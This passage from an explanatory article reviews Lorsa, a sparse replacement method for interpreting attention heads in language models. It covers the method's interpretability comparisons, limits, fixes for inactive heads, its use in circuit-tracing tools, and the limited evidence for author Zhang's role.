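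The authors made 24 comparisons across the model's layers, each with 100 heads or features per method. Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6 and significantly lower in 3, and the other 15 were ties. At the 5 percent significance level they used, chance alone would produce about one significant difference in 24, so some of the nine differences are probably real. But the differences go in both directions, and the authors reasonably claim only that the two methods are about equally interpretable.

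A head that is easy to describe may still have no effect on the model's answers, so the authors removed a head's output and measured how the model's predictions changed, a technique called path patching. They found Lorsa versions of several known types of head, including induction heads, successor heads and copy suppression heads, which make the model less likely to repeat a word. They also found attention sinks, heads that put most of their weight on the first token. The Lorsa versions are often narrower than the originals, with separate induction heads for last names, abbreviations and Italian text.

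Pythia's twelve layers have more than 70,000 Lorsa heads in total, so a thorough search would probably find one resembling any known function. The path patching results are therefore more persuasive than the resemblance.

In Llama, some heads carry a topic, such as the presidency or alcohol addiction, from a keyword to all the words after it. The authors hypothesize that these heads steer the model towards suitable vocabulary.

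### What Lorsa leaves out

The first limit that He and colleagues discuss is that Lorsa heads share query and key weights, which makes it doubtful that people can understand each head independently. Lorsa also makes larger errors than an SAE on the same layer, partly because it has to predict the layer's output from its input, which is harder than reproducing the numbers it receives, as an SAE does. But the two methods tend to fail on the same words, which suggests that both miss something about how models store information.

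Another limit is that Lorsa treats each layer separately, although a function may be spread across layers. This is a serious concern because when Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic trained one SAE on two attention layers together, it needed roughly half as many active features as two separate SAEs with the same error. In the Lorsa paper's early attempts, He and colleagues failed to find Lorsa heads that work together across layers, as ordinary induction heads do with the heads that feed them. They did recover an induction circuit in a two-layer toy model.

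Bushnaq and colleagues raise a more basic objection to methods of this kind. A substitute that imitates a layer's output has a different form from the original network, so it is hard to relate its parts to the network's weights. It can also produce the same output by different steps. Tracing Lorsa heads back to the original attention heads helps, but it doesn't fully answer the objection.

The authors also report that a majority of Lorsa heads are inactive, which wastes most of the computation. Here their group has made progress. Wang and colleagues measured how many dimensions a layer's output really uses. They divided the spread of the output along each of its main directions by the total to get shares p_k, and calculated

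effective rank = exp(−Σ p_k log p_k).

The measure would be 4,096 if outputs spread equally in all 4,096 directions of Llama-3.1-8B, and 1 if they spread in a single direction. Attention outputs reached about 60 percent of the maximum, compared with about 90 percent for MLP outputs. A component that starts training in a direction the layer hardly uses may never become active.

The remedy is to start components in the directions that the layer uses. For Lorsa, Wang and colleagues also matched each group of heads to an original head and started the group with that head's query and key weights. This sharply reduced the number of inactive heads and made Lorsa more accurate. They say the causal mechanism is unresolved, but the remedy's success is good evidence that the starting directions matter.

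### From single layers to whole models

Lorsa has since become part of a larger tool. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's MLPs with more interpretable components, called transcoders, and drew graphs of the steps that lead to an answer. They did not replace attention in the same way. According to the project page of *Llamascopium*, the software library of Fudan's OpenMOSS team, the team introduced "complete replacement models", which combine transcoders with Lorsa, on 12 February 2026.

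In April, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that visitors to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, could generate such graphs for the small language model Qwen3-1.7B. For each Lorsa head in a graph, the site shows which features at the two positions led the head to attend from one to the other. Jermyn and colleagues had described why models attend where they do as the core remaining problem. The graphs make real progress on it, but they inherit any errors the replacement layers make.

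A revised version of the Lorsa paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. In it, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) also report "subtoken induction heads", which match characters inside tokens instead of whole tokens.

### Zhang's part in the work

Zhang is seventh of the eight authors in both versions. The 2025 paper lists him under the OpenMOSS team at Fudan's School of Computer Science. It credits Zhengfu He and Junxuan Wang with equal contributions and names Xipeng Qiu as corresponding author, but does not describe what each person did. Names near the end of a machine-learning paper often belong to senior researchers who advised on it, but that convention is not grounds for crediting Zhang with Lorsa's design.

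Zhang is not an author of any of the four interpretability papers that OpenMOSS lists for 2024. One of them, *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), names Zhengfu He as leader of the team's interpretability project. Zhang is also not listed as an author of the follow-up on inactive heads, which has five authors, or of the software library, which has eight.
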